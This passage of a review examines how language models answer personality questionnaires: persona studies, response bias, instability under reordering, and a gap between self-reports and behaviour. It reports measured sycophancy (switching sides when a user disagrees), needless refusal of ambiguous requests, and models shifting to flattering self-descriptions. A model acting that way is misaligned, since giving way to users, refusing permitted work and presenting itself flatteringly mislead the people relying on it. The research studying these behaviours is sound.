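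The kind of persona matters too. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two sets of personas. One set had 150 generic personas, each made of four or five random sentences about somebody's life. The other had 1,000 demographic personas based on real participants in a BBC survey, with facts such as age, occupation, income and number of children.

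GPT-4 did best with the generic personas. Most of its items loaded on the intended factors about as strongly as they do in people, but only one neuroticism item had a loading of at least 0.40. The five traits correlated with one another much more strongly than they do in people. With the demographic personas, the researchers could not fit five factors to GPT-4's answers, probably because the traits overlapped so much.

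A good fit to a factor model can be misleading. When GPT-3.5 answered as demographic personas, its answers fit about as well as real people's on two of the three measures of fit that Petrov and colleagues used, although most of the loadings were below 0.50. A factor model can fit well when items barely correlate, because it has few correlations to reproduce.

Even a perfect simulator couldn't tell from someone's age and income whether they were sociable, so it is unsurprising that the models missed the real participants' trait scores by an average of about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. But the limited demographic information doesn't explain why the models' answers failed to produce five factors. A good novelist who knew only a character's age and job could still invent a coherent temperament, and across a thousand such characters the usual traits should emerge.

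### Valid scores in larger models

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about 18 models. They combined 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing each item and five of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent completed a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and 11 tests of related characteristics. They presented every item separately and recorded the answer option the model gave the highest probability.

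Scores on a valid test of extraversion should correlate strongly with scores on another extraversion test and much less with scores for other traits. Serapio-García and colleagues report the average correlation between the two Big Five questionnaires for the same trait, and how far it exceeds the average correlation for different traits. The last column of this table shows the first number minus the second, which is the average correlation for different traits, ignoring whether the correlations are positive or negative.

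| Model | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Google's PaLM 540B, trained to follow instructions | 0.90 | 0.39 |

The larger post-trained models' scores also correlated with the other tests much as people's scores do. In PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement. Base models did very badly on nearly every check.

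Serapio-García worked on both this study and the one by Petrov and colleagues, and the studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The Big Five are only weakly correlated in people, so correlations of about 0.4 between different traits are substantial. By that standard, both studies found that the traits overlap too much. Serapio-García and colleagues set the threshold at a gap of 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation, and PaLM 540B and GPT-4o met it. The study's main tests compared total scores and did not require the individual items to form five factors.

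Longer questionnaires also help. The 300-item questionnaire has 60 items for each trait, compared with 12 in the BFI-2, and Sühr and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the disagreement. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a test that is n times as long:

new reliability = n × old reliability / (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

GPT-3.5's internal consistency on the BFI-2 was about 0.70 when it answered each item in a fresh conversation. With five times as many similar items, it would rise to about 0.92 without any change in the model. Adding items makes the total score more precise, but the score may still measure the wrong trait.

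How researchers record answers may also matter. Sühr and colleagues limited the GPT models to a single token and scored any reply that was not a valid answer code as a 3, the midpoint of the scale. Petrov and colleagues allowed longer replies and took the first digit in each. They noticed that replies that began with words usually still contained a sensible answer. Scoring such replies as 3s would weaken the correlations between items, though how much depends on how often it happened.

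The favourable study also has a weakness. Its 1,250 simulated respondents were far from independent, because they came from only 50 self-descriptions. Each respondent also kept the same self-description for every test, so the high correlations mainly show that a model is good at playing a character: it draws similar conclusions from a self-description when two questionnaires ask about the same trait in different words.

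This skill seems to improve with reasoning ability. Within families of post-trained models, the larger ones usually gave more reliable and valid answers, and Serapio-García and colleagues point out that the same models do better on tests of reading and reasoning. This correlation doesn't show that models that reason better have more of a personality of their own.

Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to change a persona's traits one at a time. Their prompts described a character with adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent", at nine levels from extremely low to extremely high. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80. The other traits stayed fairly stable. In one version of PaLM, openness remained near the midpoint while the researchers moved each of the other four traits up or down. Conscientiousness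 and neuroticism shifted more than openness did when the prompt targeted another trait, but less than when it targeted them directly. A prompt can therefore change one of a character's traits with little change in the others. Training might have quite different effects, because it alters the model's weights as well as the role it is playing.

### Newer models

The newest model in the table above is GPT-4o, from 2024, and the models that performed worst in the persona studies are older still. More recent models also give internally consistent answers when they play personas, as Llama 2 and GPT-4 did. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave the BFI to 11 models and found that average internal consistency, or how well the items for one trait go together, was between 0.79 and 0.86, depending on the trait. These figures match those of American college students, but a single factor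 running through the whole questionnaire could also produce them. The scores also predicted almost nothing about what the models did.

Without personas, the newer models mostly present the same agreeable character. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared published findings with six features that psychologists expect of personality, including stability over time and influence on behaviour, and concluded that models fully meet none of them. One of the six is that individuals differ, but most studies find that models score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. When models score alike, correlations across them reveal less about how traits are related, but the similarity isn't evidence that the traits are absent.

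The remaining differences between models do not look much like the Big Five. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that scored higher on kindness, fairness or emotional stability tended to score higher on the other two as well, and lower on dominance, excuses for immoral behaviour and sadistic impulses. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used questions written for language models and found five factors distinct from the Big Five.

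We would expect roughly this pattern if post-training had created a new cluster of traits, since developers reward kindness, calm and restraint together. However, response bias could produce the same pattern if some models favour the best-sounding answer more strongly than others. Nine models are also too few to separate several factors.

Some models also decline to describe themselves in human terms. In the study of nine models, about 13% of items never received a valid answer, even after repeated attempts. The rate was 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and under 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. About a quarter of the answers on extraversion were missing, compared with very few on dominance or sadism, perhaps because a model can reject cruelty without having had human social experiences such as going to a party. Any analysis of extraversion therefore relies on the models and items that did produce answers,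 which may not be typical.

### Reordering and rewording the questions

Answers that shift for irrelevant reasons can make a real trait hard to detect. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues measured these shifts in 25 openly available models, using a method they call PERSIST. The models answered the BFI and a 27-item questionnaire on three dark traits in 250 random orders. In most of the experiments, they also set the randomness of the output to zero, so any change in the answers came from the order of the questions.

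Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A standard deviation of 0.3 is fairly modest, since a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 3 in the other has exactly that. A trait score also averages several answers, so small shifts partly cancel unless the order pushes them all in the same direction. But the larger models gave more extreme answers, and an answer at the end of the scale has less room to move. Tosato and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the larger models' apparent stability.

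The researchers also replaced each question with 100 paraphrases, which they checked for equivalent meaning. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing increased the variation beyond what reordering alone had caused, but it made no clear difference in the 19 smaller models. Larger models may therefore be steadier overall but still depend on a question's exact wording.

Models' answers varied more from run to run when they wrote out their reasoning first, because they produced different justifications each time. Seeing their earlier answers made the larger models more consistent but the smaller ones much less consistent. A small model's first few answers may push the later ones in the same direction. If so, starting with a different question would lead to a different personality. In a factor analysis, such runs could look like respondents who differ on one broad trait.

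Tosato and colleagues rewrote questions about human life to suit a chatbot, for instance changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied just as much, so such questions were not the main cause of the instability. Models' answers varied less than the default assistant's when they were told to play a Buddhist monk, and more when they were told to play a person with schizophrenia.

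Tosato and colleagues' results weaken any study that gives each model a questionnaire once, in one order and one wording, because a small difference between two models could easily disappear or reverse if the questions came in another order. The results don't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. The evidence consists of questionnaire answers, and the researchers compared the models with published human averages rather than with people who had answered reordered questions.

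### The structure of traits in language

Models can learn which traits go together in people even if their own answers don't follow that pattern. Many psychologists accept the lexical hypothesis that people invent words for the most important differences between them. If this is true, the structure of personality should be present in ordinary text, and a model trained to predict text should have learned it.

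Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, looked for the human dimensions of personality in DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model that fills in blanks and cannot hold a conversation. They gave it sentences in which a speaker reports what friends say about their personality. Each sentence contained two blanks and one of 435 adjectives, such as "condescending". To predict the missing words, DeBERTa represents each blank as a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers averaged the two lists for each adjective, then calculated the correlation between each pair of averages. This let them run a factor analysis of personality words without surveying anyone.

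Cutler and Condon compared the result with nearly 900 sets of ratings in which people had used the same adjectives to describe themselves or someone they knew. They used the congruence coefficient, which measures how similar two factors' loadings are and equals 1 when the loadings have the same pattern. The coefficients for the first three factors were 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. By the guideline the researchers adopted, a value between 0.85 and 0.94 indicates fair similarity, so only the first factor meets that standard. Neuroticism and openness appeared weakly and inconsistently.

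However, the human ratings do not divide neatly into five factors, which together explained only 22.4% of the variance. When Cutler and Condon extracted just three factors, these matched agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness almost perfectly. The language model therefore came closest to the human pattern on the three most robust factors.

Later language models gave a stronger result, but on easier material. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave several models personal stories and measured the probability each model assigned to each of 100 adjectives as a description of the story's author. Five dimensions accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and each corresponded to one of the Big Five. But GPT-4 had written the stories, with instructions to portray authors who were high or low on each of the Big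 Five, so the models were detecting differences that GPT-4 had put there. The study shows that models can recognise these traits in a text. It does not show that they would arrive at the same five dimensions from descriptions of real people.

In this study, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B used the five dimensions to identify whether an author was high or low on a trait, and was right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for the version trained as an assistant. The base version was also more accurate in both pairs of smaller Llama models. Yet in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, the base versions of the earlier Llama 2 produced questionnaire scores that were unrelated from one test to the next. A base model may have learned a good deal about human personality and still be unable to answer a questionnaire consistently as one person. If so, post-training does more to make the answers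 consistent than to teach the model about traits.

Much of the human pattern is already present in the wording of the questionnaires. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) used a language model to turn each of 50 Big Five items into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its meaning. They factor-analyzed the similarities between these lists and compared the results with the answers of 874,434 people. Items with more similar meanings tended to receive more similar answers (r = 0.46). Three of the five factors each corresponded mainly to a single trait, while the other two mixed extraversion with agreeableness. Congruence with the closest human factor ranged from 0.92 for openness to 0.52 for agreeableness.

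Openness was among the weakest traits in Cutler and Condon's analysis and the strongest in this one, so how well a trait emerges from language depends on the model, the words and the method. Analysing wording by similarity alone also does not reveal when one statement contradicts another. People who agree that they are talkative tend to disagree that they are quiet, but in the 50 items, statements from opposite ends of one trait were hardly more similar in meaning than statements about two different traits (0.58 compared with 0.57).

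Differences between how items group by meaning and how they group in people's answers can reveal what holds a cluster together. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study by Kojima and colleagues of 145 psychiatric symptoms, in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed a single factor in people's answers but not in the meanings of the items. People probably report these symptoms together because they have a common cause in the body, even though they describe them in different words. If some personality traits also occur together for bodily reasons, a model's answers could fail to show the connection unless people had written about it.

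Language models have evidently learned some of these connections. *From Five Dimensions to Many* gave various models the Big Five answers of 816 real people and asked the models to respond as each person would on nine other psychological scales. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely matched those in the people's own answers (R² above 0.89), and similarity of meaning could not fully explain this accuracy. The Big Five answers gave these models much more information about each person than the demographic personas did. With that information, the models could reproduce how traits vary together across hundreds of people, but these were not the models' own traits.

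## How much of a model's apparent personality is response bias?

When language models answer a standard personality questionnaire as themselves, most of the differences between their answers come from response bias, a tendency to choose high or low answers whatever the item says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimated that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, depending on the trait. In people, the figure is 9% to 16%. Bias this large can make unrelated traits look bundled and can hide real connections between traits.

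### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

"I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, so agreement indicates less. An anxious person will tend to agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as the midpoint of the scale, plus the effect of the trait, plus bias, plus noise:

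x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here x_ij is respondent i's answer to item j, m is the midpoint, and θ_i is the respondent's level of the trait. k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b_i is positive for a respondent who leans towards high answers, and ε_ij is noise.

Suppose Ada and Ben answer on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. Ada is fairly anxious and has no bias. Ben has average anxiety but leans one point towards agreement.

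| | Trait | Bias | Average on forward-keyed items | Average on reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |

Ada and Ben both score 4 on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items. If half the items are reverse-keyed, the scorer flips the answers to those items before averaging, so Ada's 2s become 4s and Ben's 4s become 2s. Ada then scores 4 and Ben scores 3, which are their true levels.

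The same idea gives a test for a whole group. Without noise, a respondent's averages on the two kinds of item are:

forward average = θ + b

reverse average = 2m − θ + b

Bias raises both averages, whereas the trait raises one and lowers the other. To get the covariance of the two averages across respondents, we multiply out the terms. The midpoint is constant, so it drops out, and the two terms that mix trait with bias cancel. This leaves:

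covariance = variance of bias − variance of trait

The two averages correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. When trait and bias are unrelated and noise is negligible, the share of the differences due to bias is (1 + r) / 2, where r is that correlation.

Psychologists already use a similar method for people. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* describes the random intercept model, which adds an extra factor to a factor analysis. This factor is uncorrelated with the trait and affects every item equally, whichever way the item is keyed. This model, too, makes sense only for questionnaires with reverse-keyed items.

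### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 46 openly available models and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a new conversation, without a persona and with output randomness set to zero. The researchers compared the models' answers with archived answers to the same items from 20,993 people.

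| Trait | Forward–reverse correlation in models | Forward–reverse correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | -0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | -0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | -0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | -0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | -0.82 |

People who agreed more with the 33 forward-keyed neuroticism items agreed less with the 27 reverse-keyed ones (r = −0.82), whereas models that agreed more with one set also agreed more with the other (r = 0.68). The bias share for neuroticism, calculated as (1 + r) / 2, is therefore 84% in models and 9% in people.

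Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations were still between 0.55 and 0.74.

A bias share can be high because bias varies a lot or because the trait varies little, as it would if every model were equally calm. But most of the models' estimated trait levels were near the midpoint on all five traits. A model at the midpoint for neuroticism agrees about equally that it worries and that it keeps its cool, so its answers don't indicate a nervous or a calm temperament.

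### Larger and newer models

Among the open models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The five correlations between the size of a model's bias and the logarithm of its parameter count ranged from -0.14 to -0.25, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of model size.

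The proprietary models did better than the open ones. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward-reverse correlations were weaker than the open models' but still not negative, whereas people's are. A group of models can have human-sized biases and still not show a negative correlation if the models hardly differ in the trait. Meyer and colleagues stress that ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

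They also compared the models with the average person, and both groups of models were consistently more biased. They argue that averaging removes the noise in individual people's answers. However, it also cancels real biases, since some people lean towards agreement and others away from it. The comparison with the median person is therefore a better test of whether a model is unusually biased.

The problem has not clearly gone away in newer models. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) had models answer a workplace survey in the role of 100 real Lithuanian employees. The models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, distinguished less sharply than people did between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Because they were playing employees, the result is weaker evidence about how they answer as themselves.

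### High reliability without a trait

Researchers often trust a test when its items correlate strongly. Meyer and colleagues checked whether this standard works for models by adding 24 measures of risk preference to the five personality scales. Some were questionnaires, and others were tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Lottery tasks can also be balanced by making the risky option sometimes A and sometimes B. A model that prefers risk will then switch letters, which distinguishes it from one that just favours B.

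Across the 29 measures, the larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less a measure's items correlated with one another in models (r = -0.95). When few or none of the items were reverse-keyed, the average correlation between items was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced measures, the average correlation fell to about zero. In people, the relationship was much weaker (r = -0.41), and items on balanced measures still correlated with one another.

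The equation explains this pattern. Once the scorer has flipped the reverse-keyed answers, bias raises the scores on forward-keyed items and lowers those on reverse-keyed items. Bias therefore makes items with the same keying correlate positively and items with opposite keying correlate negatively. A measure with five items of each kind has 20 pairs with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying. If answers reflected only bias, the average correlation would be (20 − 25) / 45, or about -0.11. A negative average makes Cronbach's alpha negative, as it was on some balanced measures, reaching -0.52 on one task.

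The relationship held in all ten ways the researchers presented the items, including reversing the order of the answer options and letting models see earlier items. It was also nearly the same in models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

A biased model's profile depends on which items the tester picks. Ben scores 4 on forward-keyed items alone and 2 on reverse-keyed items alone, so a tester could make him look anxious or calm. Meyer and colleagues compared such pairs of profiles on 14 measures and found a gap about twice as large for open models as for proprietary ones. The gap was also larger for risk preference than for personality, perhaps because the training data contain more about personality tests.

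Repeating a test does not separate personality from response bias. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is stable in direction and size, especially within one questionnaire, so it could make a model easy to recognise from its answers even if the model had no stable personality.

### Bias, misreading or a preference for good answers?

A model could also fail the test by misreading reverse-keyed items. Suppose an anxious model with a trait level of 4 reads "I keep my cool" as its opposite. Its averages will both be 4, like Ben's, and the equation will count a real trait as bias.

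The most obvious reason a model might misread reverse-keyed items is that it struggles with words such as "not". When Meyer and colleagues removed the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation, the correlations changed by only -0.03 to +0.08. The lottery tasks are further evidence against misreading, since swapping two options doesn't require reversed wording. One choice task is less convincing, because the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that avoided risk when it could gain and sought risk when it could lose would seem to favour one position. Misreading may also matter more for some models than for others. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that it explained certain models' answers better than a tendency to agree did.

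The direction of the bias varied among the models that Meyer and colleagues tested. Some tended to give high answers and others low ones, which is hard to explain if post-training simply teaches models to agree with users. However, the study included only post-trained models, so it could not show whether the bias was already present in the base models.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) concluded that five models tended to answer "no" in English, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. The models judged legal texts by answering questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" If a model is unbiased, the percentages of "yes" answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. GPT-4o said yes 42% and 57% of the time, which is almost no bias. For the other four models, the two percentages added up to between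 120% and 130%, so they leaned towards "yes", contrary to the paper's conclusion.

Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing how often each model answered "no" with how often it chose the second option in a neutral version of the question. This comparison is mistaken because "no" corresponds to the first option in the "disagree" version. The equation avoids the mistake by directly comparing answers to opposite questions.

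Meyer and colleagues' method doesn't detect a preference for answers that sound good. A model biased toward answers that make it seem calm will disagree that it worries and agree that it keeps its cool, just as a calm respondent would. The method counts this bias as part of the trait, so even the 10% to 19% of the differences it attributes to traits may not all reflect temperament.

Models' preference for flattering answers can be strong. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models play 50 invented characters, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, every model shifted all five traits in the flattering direction. When the models instead had to choose between pairs of roughly equally flattering statements about different traits, only 4 of the 45 shifts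 remained statistically significant. In most cases, though, these choices matched the characters' intended personalities somewhat less closely than the ratings did.

This experiment shows that models can make themselves look better when told to, but it doesn't measure how much they do so by default. Still, it makes reports that models have better personalities than people harder to interpret. In November 2026, *Chatbots with personality?* from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz reported that seven models came across as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the 70 people they were compared with. We would expect these differences if the models preferred answers that sound good.

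### False bundles and hidden ones

Response bias can create a correlation between two traits that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that models answer one questionnaire about sociability and another about ambition, both with only forward-keyed items. A model that leans towards high answers will score high on both. If the traits are unrelated, equally variable and subject to the same bias, and noise is negligible, then:

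correlation between scores = variance of bias / (variance of trait + variance of bias)

If two questionnaires measure unrelated traits and all their items are forward-keyed, the expected correlation between their scores equals the share of score variance that comes from response bias. With the shares that Meyer and colleagues found, this correlation would be about 0.8 to 0.9 in models, compared with about 0.1 to 0.2 in people. If all the items on one questionnaire were reverse-keyed instead, the correlation in models would be about -0.8 to -0.9.

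Bias can also hide a real connection. Suppose two traits correlate at -0.5 and the variance of bias is half that of each trait. On forward-keyed questionnaires, the positive covariance from bias cancels the negative covariance between the traits, so the scores are uncorrelated.

This can happen even in people, whose biases are much smaller. Santalla-Banderali and Alvarado (2022), in *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited*, studied 500 workers, mostly in Ecuador. The questionnaire asks about doing one's job well, contributing beyond one's duties and harming the organisation. Only the items about harm are reverse-keyed. The answers fitted a single dimension of performance well, but only when the analysis corrected for the tendency to agree.

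The simplest remedy is a balanced questionnaire. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains that with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the tendency to agree cancels out in the total score. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the answer scale for half the items might work as well, but nobody has tested this on models.

Balancing forward- and reverse-keyed items doesn't ensure that a test measures anything useful. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* started with rating items, about half of them reverse-keyed. The resulting scales were highly reliable but barely predicted how people rated the models' behaviour.

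A habit of agreeing can't explain every pattern in models' answers. On forward-keyed scales, it would raise scores for both kindness and sadistic impulses, but in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, models that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other.

### Individuality in word ratings

Models do differ in stable ways that are not response bias. In the 74.9 million word ratings that Kriegmair and Wulff collected from ten models, 16.9% of the variance came from particular models' responses to particular words. This result is compatible with that of Meyer and colleagues, whose study Wulff also worked on, because the two studies measure different things.

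The 16.9% is a share of all the variance in the ratings, including the large differences between words that show up in every model's ratings, whereas the 81% to 90% is a share of the differences between models' averages on a personality scale. The equation for personality answers also has no term for a model's reaction to a particular item, so any such reaction counts as noise and largely disappears when researchers average about 30 items. A model could therefore react to "party" or "deadline" in a stable and distinctive way without having a general level of extraversion or conscientiousness.

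Some of the 16.9% could reflect another response style, a tendency to use the ends of the scale. Kriegmair and Wulff subtract a model's overall tendency to give high or low ratings, but not this one. A model that favors the ends of the scale would rate exciting words as more exciting than other models do, and calm words as calmer, which would look like a distinctive reaction to each word.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model's peculiarities on the other scales explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance in its peculiarities on a given scale as other models' peculiarities did. If models differed only in how widely they spread their ratings, their peculiarities would follow the same pattern, and other models' ratings would predict them equally well.

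Each model's unusual reactions therefore go together across scales. This is a kind of bundle, but it consists of judgements about words, such as how exciting or masculine they seem, and there is no evidence yet that it corresponds to any human dimension of temperament.

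## Do models behave as they describe themselves?

Questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence of how a person or a model tends to behave. They are modest but useful evidence about people, and much weaker evidence about language models, whose descriptions of their own personalities barely predict what they will do. Models do have stable habits, but researchers have had to find them by observing how models behave.

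### Personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first compared six small open models before and after post-training, using the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation (controlling oneself and pursuing goals). The post-trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied less from run to run, 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation.

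The traits were also more consistent with one another after post-training. Self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness, agreeableness, openness and extraversion and fell with neuroticism. This mostly matches findings in people, although the strongest link was with extraversion, for which the human evidence is mixed. In the base models, only the links with conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliable. But a preference for answers that sound good would also produce the post-training pattern, because it would raise all the flattering scores together.

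The researchers then gave behavioural tasks to 12 post-trained models, the six small ones and six larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Behaviour | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | Willingness to keep turning cards |
| Stereotyping | Matches words such as "good" and "bad" to names from two social groups | How one-sided the matches are |
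| Honesty about knowledge | Answers factual questions, half of them involving made-up things, and rates its confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Honesty on reflection | Reviews its answers and rates its confidence again | Gap between the two ratings |
| Sycophancy, or giving way to a user's opinion | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing view | Whether it switches sides |

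Research on humans supplied a prediction for most pairs of trait and task. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks, and people with good self-regulation tend to stereotype less. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Still, 24% is well above the 5% we would expect if self-reports and behaviour were unrelated. Perhaps the two are connected in models, but in different ways than in people. Or chance patterns may look significant because repeated runs of one model are not independent respondents.

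The largest models matched the human direction more often than the smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 64% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B 82%, compared with between 43% and 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B's result was reliably above chance, and with twelve models, the probability that at least one would pass that test by luck is about one in four.

The figures for single models come from comparing 27 runs that differed in randomness and in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They measure whether a model takes more risks in the runs where it describes itself as more extraverted, so a model whose character stayed the same in every run would show no link.

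Links between traits and behaviour are also weak in humans, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by the same research group. In a simple comparison of 27 runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant, so the study would have missed most links as weak as those in humans. However, if the true correlation were 0.20, the measured one would still have the right sign about five times in six, and most models showed the right sign no more than half the time. Unless the runs hardly differed in the traits, this is good evidence against humanlike links within a single model, but much weaker evidence about differences between models.

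A 2026 conference version of *The Personality Illusion* again covers 18 models, counting the base versions, and reaches the same conclusions.

### Playing an agreeable character

Han and colleagues also told the models to play either an agreeable character or a self-controlled one, and described each character in three different ways. They then tested how well a model's answers or behaviour predicted whether it had been told to play the agreeable character. In their main result, each standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model was playing that character by about 52. Each standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03, which was indistinguishable from no effect.

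The persona sometimes had a statistically significant effect on sycophancy, and the figure for sycophancy ranged from about 0.95 to 1.38 across the three descriptions. Telling a model to be self-controlled did not reliably change its risk-taking with any of the descriptions.

The result shows that a model's description of itself can change a lot while a behaviour that researchers expected to shift with it stays almost the same. It doesn't show that the models played the role badly, since a character can be warm and cooperative without changing its mind about a moral dilemma just because a user disagrees.

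The personas also illustrate the difference between traits that vary together across a model's answers and traits that change together when a prompt targets one of them. In the post-trained models' ordinary answers, higher self-regulation went with higher openness and agreeableness. But when the researchers asked for a self-controlled character, the persona was associated with lower scores on both. Because the analysis compared runs with equal scores on the other five traits, the raw scores for openness and agreeableness may not have fallen.

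### Questions written for language models

Questionnaires written for people might cover the wrong things, since models may differ from one another mainly in ways that people don't, such as how often they refuse harmless requests. If so, questions about those behaviours should predict how models act more accurately.

Juan Manuel Contreras tested this idea in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The questionnaire had 300 items covering 12 kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, needless refusal, unrequested detail and hedging. 240 items were statements to rate, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

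Factor analysis of the rating items produced five factors. These were almost the same in the first 15 runs and the last 15 (congruence coefficients of at least 0.957). Leaving out any one developer's models usually made little difference, although the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. The models also completed a Big Five questionnaire, and none of the five factors correlated reliably with any of the Big Five traits.

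To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday prompts five times each, producing 2,500 responses. Three AI models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Factor | How a high-scoring model describes itself | Correlation of self-report with people's ratings | Correlation of AI ratings with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, gives structured answers | 0.18 | 0.59 |
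| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | -0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | -0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of help | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Models' self-reports correlated only 0.09 on average with people's ratings, with a plausible range of -0.07 to 0.18. The people and the AI raters agreed fairly well with each other, so poor ratings can't explain the low correlation. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, where people's ratings were the most reliable of the five but had no positive relationship with how guarded the models described themselves. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than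 average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation was 0.40, which is 71% of the maximum of about 0.56 that the noise in the ratings allowed. But self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), and was more closely related to how often the model offered further help (0.35).

For responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated 0.53 with AI ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models, so relying on AI raters would have been misleading. Post-training may give models similar ideas of what a good assistant is like, which would influence both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so it may not hold up in a larger study.

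This design makes it hard to attribute the results to human vocabulary. If the Big Five failed only because its questions ask about human activities such as going to parties, questions about disclaimers and refusals should have worked much better. The question format could still be responsible, since rating items and scenario items about the same behaviours ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of -0.07. Contreras also derived the factors from models' answers, and the models' behaviour may vary along different dimensions.

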